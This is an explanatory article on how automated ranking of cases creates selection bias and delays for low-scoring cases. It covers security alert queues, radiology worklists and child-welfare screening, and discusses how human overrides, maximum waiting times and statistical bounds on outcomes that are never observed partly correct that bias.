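# Selection bias from automatic task prioritisation, and how far human override corrects it

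## What is automatic task prioritisation, and how can it skew what people see?

Automatic task prioritisation uses software to set the order in which people examine incoming cases, or to select which ones they examine at all. A case may be a medical scan, a phone call about a child, a security alert or a research paper. Hospitals, public agencies and companies rank cases because more arrive than their staff can examine. The number staff can examine in a given period is their review capacity. The software, or ranking system, scores every case, and people start with the highest-scoring ones.

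Ranking directs scarce attention to the cases where it is most likely to be useful. But staff then see only a selected part of what came in, and that part may differ from the rest in ways nobody checks. When the system mistakenly puts a harmless alert at the top of the queue, staff lose a few minutes, but whoever opens it can see that it is harmless. Mistakes among the cases no one opens stay hidden, however carefully staff review the others. How far people can correct a ranking by overriding it therefore depends a great deal on where its mistakes are.

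### Why organisations rank cases, and how

Computer security is an extreme case of this shortage. Companies run software that raises an alert whenever network activity matches a suspicious pattern, and a team of analysts, the security operations centre, reads the alerts. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a paper on how such teams narrow their detection rules, cites one centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. True attacks accounted for 0.01 per cent, or between two and thirteen alerts a day. Another 27 per cent were attempted attacks that compromised nothing, and 49 per cent correctly matched activity that had a business reason.

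More accurate detectors help less than one might expect because attacks are rare. Suppose one event in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches every attack but also flags 1 per cent of harmless events. It will raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. In their survey of the field, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) call this base-rate problem a primary cause of analysts' fatigue, two decades after Axelsson formalised it.

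Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026), in *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, explain how one widely used score comes about. Their system, which Microsoft supplies to tens of thousands of customers, ranks incidents, meaning bundles of related alerts. It breaks each incident *i* into components, such as the detector that fired, the attack technique and the importance of the machine at risk. Each component *c* gets points, and the score is their sum:

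$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_{c} \text{rarity}(c) \times \text{frequency}(c,i), \qquad \text{rarity}(c) = \log\frac{N+1}{n_c+1}$$

Here *N* is the number of incidents in the last 30 days of training data, and *n_c* is the number of those that contain the component. A rare component therefore adds much more to the score than one present in nearly every incident, which adds almost nothing. Frequency rises when a component recurs within the incident, but it levels off so that one noisy detector cannot dominate the score. Microsoft's security researchers can also multiply a component's rarity by a factor between 0.1 and 2, mostly to reduce the weight of low-value components. Although the formula favours rare components, one that is entirely new to the system adds no points until a later training run includes it.

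An organisation can use the scores to sort cases into a worklist, the queue from which people take their next case. It can also set a cut-off and drop every case below it, or attach a flag, a mark showing that a case, or part of it, needs a person's attention. Ndichu and colleagues separate filtering, which removes alerts before they reach the analysts' queue, from prioritisation, which orders the alerts that remain. In practice, prioritisation can also act as a filter, because if the shift ends before the worklist is finished, the worklist has a cut-off that nobody chose. This shows up in one of the survey's measures of overload, the "uninvestigated rate", which is the share of all alerts on which no analyst reached a decision.

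Radiology departments use the worklist form. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) reviews tools that screen incoming head scans, chest X-rays and scans of the lung arteries for signs of an emergency, and move suspicious ones up the radiologist's list. In one deployment, the median time to detect bleeding inside the skull fell from 512 minutes to 19.

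Staff at the child-abuse hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a screening tool when deciding which reports to investigate. State law requires the county to investigate allegations of physical or sexual abuse, but staff have discretion over reports of a general risk of harm, such as neglect or truancy, which made up 11,751 of the 15,768 referrals in 2017. According to the county Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the first version of the tool weighed more than 100 factors for each child on a referral and showed staff only the highest child's score, from 1 to 20. The riskiest scores carried a "mandatory screen-in" flag, which meant the referral was to be investigated unless a supervisor decided otherwise. Between August 2016 and November 2018, staff investigated 61 per cent of the "mandatory" referrals and 31 per cent of those with low scores.

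NICE's *Priority Screening Algorithm* describes how the organisation, which writes clinical guidance for England, sorts research papers for screening. A reviewer reads some titles and abstracts and marks each paper as relevant or not. The software fits a statistical model to those decisions, scores the unread papers and re-sorts them, at first after every 25 decisions. Previously, staff read the papers in no particular order. The reviewer still decides on every paper that comes up, but it is hard to know when to stop because there is no published guidance on where to set the threshold. Staff do not use the tool very often, and some dislike having the irrelevant papers left to the end because it makes the work feel longer.

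### Exclusion, delay and framing

A low score can harm a case in more than one way. The most obvious is exclusion. Nobody reviews an alert that scores below the cut-off, or an abstract ranked below the point where the reviewer stopped, so nobody can notice that the score was wrong.

Exclusion can also happen at a later step. A person handles every referral at the Allegheny hotline, but if staff screen a referral out, the family is not investigated, and the county would learn most from an investigation. In Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), evaluators from Stanford University found that after the tool and its accompanying policies were introduced, staff investigated lower-risk referrals less often and higher-risk ones substantially more often. Repeat referrals became less likely in every risk group except the highest. This is some reassurance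 about the low scores, though a repeat referral only happens if someone calls again.

Delay means a person still opens the case, but late. Radiology is the typical setting, because a radiologist normally reads every scan on the list eventually. Each scan that moves up pushes others down, so a scan the system wrongly scores as routine waits behind scans that arrived after it. How much this harms the patient depends on the length of the list and how quickly the undetected condition does damage.

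Framing is harder to observe. A person opens the case on time but gives it less attention because of its label. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians who accept a system's guidance and stop looking for confirming evidence, an effect "reportedly strongest" when the system marks a case as normal. If that is right, a missing flag can do harm even when staff read the whole list.

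However, labels do not always have this effect. Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extremely high or low ones, but even then were unlikely to change a decision to match the score. Allegheny County withholds the score from the staff who investigate, which at least prevents it from influencing what they find in the home.

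### Errors of the system and errors of the reader

A false negative is a case that needed attention but that the system scored low or did not flag. The term refers only to the system's output, not to what people then do. Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output more weight than the other available evidence warrants. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, adopt a definition in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

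*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on decision aids, distinguishes two opposite errors that the bias can cause. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid did not detect it. They make a commission error when they follow an automated warning or directive without checking it against other information, or even though that information contradicts it. In the prescribing study by Lyell and colleagues, medical students used simulated software that, in some scenarios, gave no warning about a dangerous drug and a false warning about a safe one. Students made an omission error if they prescribed the dangerous drug, and a commission error if they withheld the safe one because of the warning.

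Those students could have caught the system's mistake because they had the prescription in front of them and easy access to a drug reference. But training in vigilance will not help an analyst with alert number 800 if the analyst never reaches it.

Unopened cases also affect what an organisation believes. Selection bias is the error of drawing conclusions about all cases from a subset that was not chosen at random. In *Look and You Will Find It*, a paper on fraud detection, Weerts, Theunissen and Willemsen (2023) use the term for the non-random selection itself. They say some of this selection is unavoidable when real cases are rare, checking is expensive and resources are limited, and they warn that it can grow if the system then trains on the cases it selected. The selection misleads people when they assume the opened cases represent everything that came in, though it need not mislead them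 about the opened cases themselves.

An override is a person's decision to depart from the system's order, flag or recommendation. An override is corrective if the system was wrong about the case. Override rates vary widely. Microsoft's customers kept the default order in 97.4 per cent of the 354,403 sessions that Freitas and colleagues analysed. In Allegheny County, 39 per cent of the "mandatory" referrals did not go to investigation. We can't tell from these figures how many overrides were corrective, because that would require knowing whether the system was right in each case.

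### An invented example: 1,000 alerts

In this invented example, a security team receives 1,000 alerts, of which 40 are real. Thirty of the real alerts are of a familiar kind that resembles past attacks, and 10 are of an unfamiliar kind. Staff can read only 100 alerts. The ranking system's top 100 include 27 of the familiar real alerts and 2 of the unfamiliar ones, and staff recognise every real alert they open.

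| | Familiar kind | Unfamiliar kind | All real alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among all 1,000 alerts | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| In the top 100, so staff find them | 27 (90%) | 2 (20%) | 29 (72.5%) |
| Among the 900 unread alerts | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Expected finds from 100 alerts read at random | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Staff find 72.5 per cent of the real alerts overall, but they find 90 per cent of the familiar kind and only 20 per cent of the unfamiliar kind. As a result, the unfamiliar kind makes up 25 per cent of the real problems but about 7 per cent of those found (2 out of 29). A manager who planned the team's defences from its record of confirmed attacks would think the unfamiliar kind was much rarer than it is.

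The team cannot calculate the 72.5 per cent, because they know only that they read 100 alerts and that 29 were real. The total of 40 is known only because the example is invented. The team's day would have looked the same if none of the 900 unread alerts had been real. Readers can dismiss the 71 harmless alerts in the top 100, but they can find any of the 11 real alerts in the unread pile only if someone opens an alert for a reason other than its score.

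Ranking still serves this team well. If the team read 100 alerts at random, it would find about 4 real ones, and it would have to read 725 to expect 29. Even for the unfamiliar kind, the team finds 2 with the ranking, compared with an expected 1 from random reading.

Real systems can show gains of a similar size. Freitas and colleagues had security experts review the full incident queues of 1,000 organisations, without seeing the system's scores, and pick the incidents that deserved attention first. On average, 92.8 per cent of the system's top ten were also in the experts' top ten, compared with 52.1 per cent for sorting by severity, 13.7 per cent for sorting by time and 9.5 per cent for random choice. These figures measure agreement only on incidents already in the queue, and the system cannot surface an attack that never became an incident. There has been less evidence for security alerts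 more broadly. Practitioners say that ranking by risk finds more true alerts for less reading, but *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026), which sets out to test this claim, says there had been no sound quantitative evaluation of it.

People without a ranking system rarely read at random. They select by time of arrival, a crude severity label or their own judgement. Research for Allegheny County DHS found that before the department began using its model, hotline staff had screened out one in four of the children whom the model would have sent for investigation. They had also investigated 48 per cent of the lowest-risk cases, and only 1 per cent of those investigations led to a placement in care within two years.

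Ranking causes trouble in the invented example because the team doesn't measure what it left unread and because the misses are uneven. If the 11 missed alerts had been a representative sample of the 40, about 8 would have been familiar and 3 unfamiliar, and the record of confirmed attacks would at least have had the right proportions. Instead, 8 of the 11 are unfamiliar, the kind the team knows least about.

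## What happens to the cases at the bottom of the queue?

In radiology, a low score usually means that a patient waits longer. The delay is fairly easy to measure because hospital systems record when a scan joined the list and when a radiologist first opened it.

### Why one scan's gain is another's delay

A ranking system adds no radiologists, so the time that flagged scans gain has to come from the rest. If radiologists read at the same speed as before, and flagged scans take as long to read as the rest, the average wait over all scans does not change at all:

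$$p\,W_{+} + (1-p)\,W_{-} = W$$

Here *p* is the share of scans that the software flags, *W₊* and *W₋* are the average waits for flagged and unflagged scans, and *W* is the average wait when radiologists read scans in order of arrival.

*Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) models such a queue for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears this kind of software for sale. In its main example, one radiologist takes an average of ten minutes per scan, and incoming scans fill 80 per cent of the radiologist's time. One scan in ten shows the disease. The software flags 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 12 per cent of the rest, so it flags about 20 per cent of all scans. The radiologist stops reading an unflagged scan whenever a flagged one arrives.

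For a simple queue with random arrivals, the average wait is the reading time multiplied by load/(1 − load), where the load is the fraction of the radiologist's time that the scans take up. If the radiologist reads scans in order of arrival, the average wait is 10 × 0.8/0.2 = 40 minutes. Flagged scans wait only behind other flagged scans, so their load is about 0.16 and their average wait is about 2 minutes. The equation above then gives an average wait of about 50 minutes for the unflagged scans.

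Patients with the disease therefore wait about 4 minutes on average instead of 40, which matches the saving of roughly 36 minutes that Thompson and colleagues report. But the software misses the disease in one in twenty of these patients, and those patients wait about 50 minutes. A department that tracked only the average wait for diseased patients would see a large improvement and miss the longer waits in this group.

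The size of the effect depends heavily on how busy the department is. When scans fill 30 per cent of the radiologist's time, the wait for a scan read in order of arrival is only about 4 minutes, so ranking can change it little. The effect also depends on how much the software flags, because if it flags everything, scans are again read in order of arrival. Ranking helps flagged patients most in busy, short-staffed departments, where it also delays the others most.

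An accurate tool can still delay urgent patients whose condition it isn't designed to detect, and its accuracy figures don't measure that delay. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) extends the FDA model to several diseases and several tools at once. One of its simulations has three brain emergencies: a blocked large artery, bleeding beneath the brain's outer covering (subdural) and bleeding into the space around the brain (subarachnoid). The department has tools for the first two only. Patients with those two conditions wait less than they would in order of arrival, and patients with subarachnoid bleeding wait considerably longer.

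A subdural tool that raises more false alarms can help patients with subarachnoid bleeding, because both kinds of bleeding are found on the same type of scan. If the department sets the tool to flag more freely, it moves some subarachnoid cases up the queue by accident. At a loose enough setting, subarachnoid cases are read sooner than they would be without the tool.

By then the FDA had cleared more than 87 triage tools for radiology, most of which look for a single condition. Mastrianni and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had quantified the delay to deprioritised patients, and they could not check their model of several tools against hospital records. But a group in Hamburg had simulated something similar for chest X-rays five years earlier.

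### The Hamburg simulation

Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, built a computer model of the chest X-ray list at the University Medical Center Hamburg-Eppendorf. They used 1,408 real examinations from two separate weeks to work out how quickly X-rays arrived and how quickly radiologists finished reports at each hour of the day, counting breaks and phone calls as part of the reporting time. A radiologist annotated another 600 examinations to establish how common each finding was. Pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) appeared in 3.8 per cent, and 31 per cent were normal.

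The third input was the error rate of a neural network that looks for eight findings. Two radiologists ranked the findings by urgency, with pneumothorax first and foreign objects last, and the simulation placed each image on the list by the most urgent finding the network reported. The simulation ran for 11,000 simulated days, or about 1,000,000 images, in order of arrival and then in several versions of AI order. It measured the time until the radiologist finished the report.

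| Minutes until the report | Pneumothorax, average | Pneumothorax, longest | Normal, average | Normal, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80.1 | 890 | 80.2 | 940 |
| AI order | 35.6 | 1,178 | 113.9 | 2,093 |
| AI order, more sensitive setting | 36.7 | 1,293 | 101.8 | 2,094 |
| AI order with a maximum waiting time | 38.5 | 979 | 114.4 | 1,412 |
| AI order, error-free software | 30.3 | 320 | 131.5 | 2,087 |

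Ordering cases by AI cut the average wait for pneumothorax by more than half, but the longest wait rose from about 15 hours to nearly 20. The longest wait more than doubled for some other findings, including congestion (fluid backing up in the lungs), where it rose from 15.3 hours to 33.6.

When images are read in order of arrival, only the images already on the list can delay a new one. On a ranked list, an image at the bottom also waits for every flagged image that arrives later, and it may not be read until the list is almost empty. The simulated radiologist limited this wait by clearing the whole list once every 24 hours, but a department with a permanent backlog has no such limit.

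With error-free software, the longest wait for pneumothorax drops to 320 minutes, so the dangerous waits in the other versions come from false negatives. Normal images wait longer than in any other version, because none of them moves up the queue on a false positive. Their delay comes from the reordering itself, and more accurate software would lengthen it slightly.

### Why a more sensitive setting did not help

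In its standard setting, the network missed 18 per cent of pneumothoraces and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of images without one. Baltruschat and colleagues also tried a setting that missed only 5 per cent but wrongly flagged 20 per cent of images without a pneumothorax. With that setting, the longest wait rose from 1,178 minutes to 1,293, even though the network missed fewer cases.

They do not explain this result in detail, but the arithmetic suggests two causes. A million images contain about 38,000 pneumothoraces, of which the network misses about 1,900, compared with about 6,900 before. The longest wait depends on a single image, and any of the 1,900 missed images could arrive at a bad time with no other flag to raise its priority. Each missed image also has more false alarms ahead of it than before.

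For the same reason, the longest wait is a poor guide to how many patients waited dangerously long. The more sensitive setting probably reduced that number, since it produced far fewer misses. A department choosing between the settings would want to know how many pneumothoraces waited more than, say, four hours.

### A maximum waiting time

The remedy that did work was to move any image to the front of the queue once it had waited for a set time, whatever its score. This cut the longest wait for pneumothorax to 979 minutes and raised the average by only about 3 minutes, to 38.5. It doesn't require anyone to suspect that a particular score is wrong, which is useful when wrongly scored images look exactly like the correctly scored normal images around them.

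If the time limit is too short, nearly every image reaches it and the list goes back to order of arrival, so the rule cannot come close to the 320 minutes achieved with error-free software. The rule removed most of the extra delay for pneumothorax and slightly more than half of it for congestion. The longest wait for pneumothorax was still 10 per cent above that under order of arrival, and for congestion it was 1,357 minutes, compared with 916 under order of arrival. Baltruschat and colleagues' claim that the rule solves the problem of false negatives therefore seems too strong.

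The simulation may also make the software look better than it is. The network's error rates came mainly from images of outpatients, and the group expected it to do worse on the hospital's own patients, who were mostly inpatients. The model also gave a small pneumothorax the same urgency as a life-threatening one.

### What hospitals have measured

Field studies mostly report how much faster radiologists reach flagged scans. In one study of brain haemorrhage detection, for example, the time fell from 512 to 19 minutes for routine scans that the software flagged. According to *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* (2023), the radiologists did not know that software had reordered their list, so the gain came from the order alone.

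In *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, Ginat (2021) reports how long unflagged scans waited. The study covers 8,723 head scans at one US academic hospital, of which the software flagged 1,829 for possible bleeding. Among outpatients, radiologists opened flagged scans after 70 minutes on average and unflagged ones after 674. The difference was much smaller for patients already in hospital (352 minutes against 390, with identical medians), and for emergency patients it was small enough to be due to chance. Emergency scans were already handled quickly, so the software had little room to speed them up.

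It is unclear how much of the 674 minutes was due to ranking, because Ginat has no figures from before the software arrived, and outpatient scans at that hospital already came after emergency and inpatient ones. Only 39 outpatient scans were flagged, too few to have pushed the other 379 back very far. The software also missed about 12 per cent of haemorrhages, and Ginat does not report those patients' waits separately.

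*Clinical Impact of an AI Decision Support System* (2024), another study of brain haemorrhage, counts a flagged patient as having gained time if the report came sooner than the median for unflagged patients in the same urgency category. If ranking slows the reporting of unflagged scans, that median rises and the benefit looks larger than it is. The researchers did not re-examine the 2,018 unflagged scans, so they could not say how many haemorrhages were among them.

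A similar gap appears in a reading experiment on aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. In *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI*, Cotena, Ayobi and colleagues (2024) had three radiologists read the same 95 scans with and without software made by the company that employs several of the paper's authors. For the 33 dissections the software caught, the average time until diagnosis fell from 15.84 minutes to 5.07. That average excludes the two dissections the software missed, which ranking would have moved down the queue.

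The same paper's averages for all 95 scans imply that the average time for the other 62 fell from about 17.9 minutes to about 16.5. They were not delayed as a group, because the radiologists also read each scan faster with the software, in 14 seconds instead of 21. The equation at the start of this section assumes a constant reading speed, but here the speed increased enough to cancel the average delay.

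The largest test is a randomised trial of 93,326 chest X-rays requested by family doctors and other primary care staff in England. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, switched prioritisation on or off by the day at five hospital trusts. Radiologists and reporting radiographers saw the software's findings on both kinds of day, so the trial isolates the effect of reading order. The median time to a report fell from 47.0 hours to 34.1.

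These times cover all X-rays in each arm and are not split into flagged and unflagged. The slowest quarter of reports took more than 99 hours without prioritisation and more than 93 with it, which is mildly reassuring, although a few very long waits would not show in either figure. Since reports often took more than a day, X-rays from days with and without prioritisation probably sat on the same list, and flagged images from one day could overtake images from the day before. If so, part of the 13-hour gain came from longer waits in the comparison group.

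The faster reports made no detectable difference to patients. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days in both arms, and the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference well within chance. Woznitza and colleagues advise against using worklist prioritisation in this setting. By the same reasoning, a half-day delay to an unflagged X-ray would probably have done little harm on a pathway that takes weeks, but the same delay could seriously harm a patient with a pneumothorax or a brain haemorrhage.

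The trial also gives a rough idea of how much a miss by the software delays diagnosis when a person corrects it. In 22 of the 558 patients with cancer, the software found nothing and the human reader reported an abnormality. Their median time to diagnosis was 50 days, compared with 38 when both the software and the reader had found something, and this difference too could be due to chance. In another 33 patients neither found anything, and the median was 177 days. Some of those 33 X-rays may have shown no detectable abnormality.

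### When reading gets faster as well

A hospital study in Singapore reports much larger gains, at every level of urgency. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists read 1,054 chest X-rays twice. They first read the images in order of arrival, without AI. After a four-week break, they read them again from a list that software had sorted into critical, urgent, non-urgent and normal. The second time, they also had to use a tool that drafted a report from the software's findings, and they accepted or rejected each finding in the draft.

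The median time from the start of the session to the finished report fell from 563 minutes to 19 for critical images, and from 672 to 64 for those labelled normal. Reports on normal images still came later than those on critical ones, but far sooner than before, so the reordering does not appear to have delayed anyone's report.

The study can't show that ranking achieved this, because the radiologists got triage and the report-writing tool together, and Sridharan and colleagues could not separate their effects. Every radiologist did the AI session second, so practice and memory of the images may have helped. Turnaround was measured from the start of the reading session, so the figures are not the waits of actual patients. Faster reading also doesn't seem to account for the whole change. Average turnaround fell by 13 hours, but if the radiologists shared the images about equally, each had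 about 130, and the median saving of a minute and a half per image adds up to a little over three hours. The first session used the live list during routine work and the second used a saved set of images, which may explain much of the rest.

The median reading time for images at the bottom of the queue, which the software had labelled normal, fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds. For critical images it fell from 3 minutes to just under 2. Much of the drop for normal images may be harmless, because a normal report needs little typing and the tool had already drafted it. But some of the images labelled normal probably showed abnormalities. When the hospital earlier tested the same triage system on 20,944 X-rays, its sensitivity ranged from 82 to 93 per cent across the categories. A patient whose abnormality the software misses may therefore have their X-ray read later and much more quickly.

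The radiologists removed at least one of the software's findings in 46.7 per cent of cases and added a finding it had not flagged in 3.1 per cent. Sridharan and colleagues take both figures as signs of continued vigilance. The removals are good evidence that radiologists check the software's findings. The rate of additions is harder to interpret. The software may have missed very little, or the radiologists may have missed the same findings, since they tend to detect less where software flags nothing.

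Measuring accuracy could have helped to tell these apart, but the study did not do so. The first session produced reports without AI on all 1,054 images. The researchers did not compare those reports with the second set, so it is unclear whether the 12-second readings missed anything that the 2-minute readings found.

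## How does ranking distort what an organisation learns?

Once a radiologist has read a delayed scan, the hospital can find out whether the software scored it correctly. By contrast, a security team's records cover only the alerts its software ranked highest, yet the team uses them to judge the software, plan its defences and often train the next version.

### Selective labels

Researchers use the term "selective labels" when an organisation knows the true outcome only for cases that someone chose to examine or act on. A court learns whether a defendant would offend before trial only if a judge grants bail, and a bank learns whether a borrower would repay only if it makes the loan.

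Let *X* stand for everything the software has on record about a case, and *Y* for the true outcome (1 if the case needed attention, 0 if it did not). *Z* is 1 if someone opened the case and 0 if nobody did. The organisation wants to know P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the share of all cases with record *X* that needed attention. Its files give it only P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *Z* = 1), the share among the cases someone opened. The relation between them is

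$$P(Y{=}1\mid X) = \pi(X)\,P(Y{=}1\mid X, Z{=}1) + \big(1-\pi(X)\big)\,P(Y{=}1\mid X, Z{=}0)$$

where π(*X*) is the fraction of such cases that someone opened. The organisation can work out everything on the right-hand side except the last probability, which concerns the cases nobody opened.

In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) describe how a model trained on selected cases estimates how likely a problem is in a case that an expert already suspected, rather than in any given case.

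The two probabilities agree if opened and unopened cases with the same record are equally likely to need attention. Statisticians then call the outcomes of the unopened cases "missing at random". If every kind of case also has a real chance of being opened, the records are enough to work out a system's accuracy and fairness, as Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) show in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*.

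Records can misrepresent the true risk when people select cases using information they don't record. Suppose police officers stop 100 pedestrians whose recorded details (age, sex, place, time) are identical. Twenty behave suspiciously, and 8 of them carry contraband, as do 4 of the other 80. The officers search only the 20 who behave suspiciously. They find contraband in 40 per cent of their searches, although only 12 per cent of the pedestrians carry it. Because the search records leave out behaviour, a model trained on them would assign a 40 per cent risk to everyone with those details.

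The agreement also fails for kinds of case that nobody selects. In New Hampshire, for example, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so courts have little or no data on what such defendants would do if released. The usual statistical corrections give extra weight to selected cases of a kind that people rarely select. If people never select a kind of case, there is nothing to weight, and De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a model can then only extrapolate.

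People tend to select cases partly on things that the data leave out, so the cases they choose may differ from the rest in unrecorded ways. Software that ranks only on the recorded data *X* avoids this problem, but if it uses a fixed cut-off, no case below it is ever selected. The organisation then gets sound estimates for the kinds of case above the cut-off and none for the kinds below.

Overrides partly fill this gap. If an analyst opens a low-scoring alert because something about it looks odd, the team learns an outcome it would have missed by following the ranking. However, analysts don't pick such alerts at random. The ones they open are probably more dangerous than the ones they leave, and analysts may not record why they chose them. A team that used these overrides to estimate the danger of all low-scoring alerts would probably overestimate it.

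### Why measured accuracy looks too good

In the invented example of 1,000 alerts, the security team found 29 of the 40 real attacks. All 29 of the attacks it knows about had high scores. The team can see from its records that the system is wasteful, but not that it misses some attacks.

Some organisations make this worse by recording every unopened case as harmless. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) describes this practice in medicine, where developers of prediction models often count patients who had no laboratory test as free of the disease. A low score for an untested patient then always counts as correct. The model also learns doctors' testing habits. Doctors test women too rarely for cardiovascular disease, so a model trained on such data may recommend testing women less often than men.

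Liu and colleagues make the same point about bail. If the defendants whom judges detained would not have reoffended, accuracy measured on released defendants can overstate the algorithm's accuracy "where it matters most". In a later paper, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) warn of "deceptively optimistic evaluations" for similar reasons.

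Leaving unopened cases out of a test can also make the system look worse at telling harmless cases from harmful ones than it is. This can happen if nearly all the unopened cases are harmless and easy to recognise as such, because the test then excludes the easiest cases. A team can't tell from its own records in which direction its figures are wrong.

In an experiment reported in 2018, De-Arteaga and colleagues altered the outcomes of child-protection referrals so that staff had always been right to reject the cases they rejected. A model trained only on the accepted cases did badly on those the staff had confidently rejected, but tests on the accepted cases did not reveal this. The problem appeared only when the researchers added the rejected cases to the test, using the staff's judgement as their outcome.

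They propose the same remedy for training, which is to treat rejection as the true outcome for the kinds of case that experts almost always reject. This is reasonable if the experts agree because they know the answer, but the 2021 paper acknowledges that experts may also agree because they share a mistake. The remedy helps little when software made the selection, because a cut-off rejects the same kinds of case every time, whether or not they should be rejected.

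Doctors who treat patients with brain injuries face a version of this problem that no later check can fully resolve, because the treatment decision can prevent anyone from seeing whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) therefore evaluates models using standard measures for patients whose outcome is certain, and experts' estimates of what would have happened for the others.

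### What the records can still establish

Without assumptions about the unread alerts, the security team can say only that between 29 and 929 of its 1,000 alerts were real. More data of the same kind would not narrow that range as a share of all alerts, because some alerts in each new batch would also go unread.

*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which an organisation cannot tell which of two prediction rules is better, however many records it has. The organisation knows the outcome in 25 per cent of its cases, and half of those outcomes are positive. One rule always predicts "positive" and the other always predicts "negative", so each is wrong in half of the known cases. If all the hidden outcomes are negative, the "negative" rule is wrong in 12.5 per cent of all cases and the "positive" rule in 87.5 per cent. If all the hidden outcomes are positive, the figures are reversed.

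Without a further assumption, the overall share of positives in the example could be anywhere from 12.5 to 87.5 per cent. Mansouri narrows this range by assuming that the odds of a positive outcome differ by at most a factor of Γ between known and hidden cases with the same record. If Γ is 1, the odds are the same and the overall share is exactly 50 per cent. If Γ is 2, between one third and two thirds of the hidden outcomes are positive, so the overall share is between 37.5 and 62.5 per cent.

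Mansouri proves similar bounds for the average loss among a system's worst predictions, a natural measure when a few large errors matter more than many small ones. The bounds are as tight as the data and the chosen Γ allow. But Γ cannot be estimated from the records, so someone has to justify a value from knowledge of the field or open some of the hidden cases.

Choosing those cases well helps a great deal. Mansouri took loans with known repayments, hid some of the outcomes and then recovered about 16 per cent of them. Recovering the outcomes that could most change the risk estimate removed a median of 61 per cent of the ambiguity, compared with 16 per cent for outcomes recovered at random. However, the targeted choice relies on the assumed Γ, which a random audit does not need.

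Liu and colleagues ask whether an organisation can show, without knowing the missing outcomes, that a better algorithm exists. They fill in every missing outcome with whatever the current algorithm decided, which is the assumption most favourable to that algorithm. An organisation makes the same assumption when it records unopened low-scoring cases as harmless. If another algorithm still does better under this assumption, it does better whatever the missing outcomes are. In that situation they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both of two groups, without widening the gap between the groups' selection rates. The result covers yes-or-no outcomes, with accuracy measured as the share of correct decisions.

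These methods help less when a strict cut-off selects the cases than when people do. Mansouri's bounds require every kind of case to have had some minimum chance of being observed, and Liu and colleagues' result also excludes kinds of case for which no outcomes exist. A strict cut-off creates kinds of case that fail these conditions. If nobody has ever opened a certain kind of alert, the share of those alerts that are real attacks could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, and the team can narrow that range only with information from elsewhere.

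### The urn model of a feedback loop

If an organisation trains its ranking system on incomplete records, the gaps in those records can grow. This happens through a feedback loop, in which the system's choices determine the data it uses to make its next choices. In a minimal example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the model accepts only one type of applicant, and every applicant of that type turns out well. Retraining on the accepted applicants therefore always confirms the model, regardless of how the rejected applicants would have turned out.

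The best-known analysis of such loops concerns software that tells police where to patrol. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, imagine one officer who covers two districts. An urn holds balls of two colours, one colour for each district, and the mix represents the crime on record. Each day has three steps:

1. Draw a ball at random and send the officer to the district of that colour.
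2. Put the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour. If not, add nothing.

The aim is to patrol each district in proportion to its crime. The assumptions are generous, since the officer finds crime at exactly the true rate in every district visited, without prejudice or recording errors.

Suppose first that both districts have the same crime rate. The urn should settle at an even split, but it settles at a random one that depends on the starting balls and luck in the early days. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every split from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely.

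Now suppose an officer has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime in district A and an 11 per cent chance in district B. The correct split of patrols is 47.6 per cent to A and 52.4 per cent to B. Imagine that the urn happens to be at this split. District B now gets more patrols, and each patrol there is also more likely to find something, so its higher crime rate counts twice. Only 45.2 per cent of the new balls are for A, which pulls the urn below the correct split. The next finds are then more lopsided still. If *x* is A's current share of the balls, its share of the new ones is

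$$\frac{0.10\,x}{0.10\,x + 0.11\,(1-x)}$$

This is less than *x* unless *x* is 0 or 1. Ensign and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, B eventually gets all the patrols.

With rates this close, though, the drift is very slow. If the districts start with equal records, B's record would have to grow about 100-billion-fold before B got ten patrols for each one in A. Over any realistic period, the starting records and early luck would matter far more than the one-point difference in crime.

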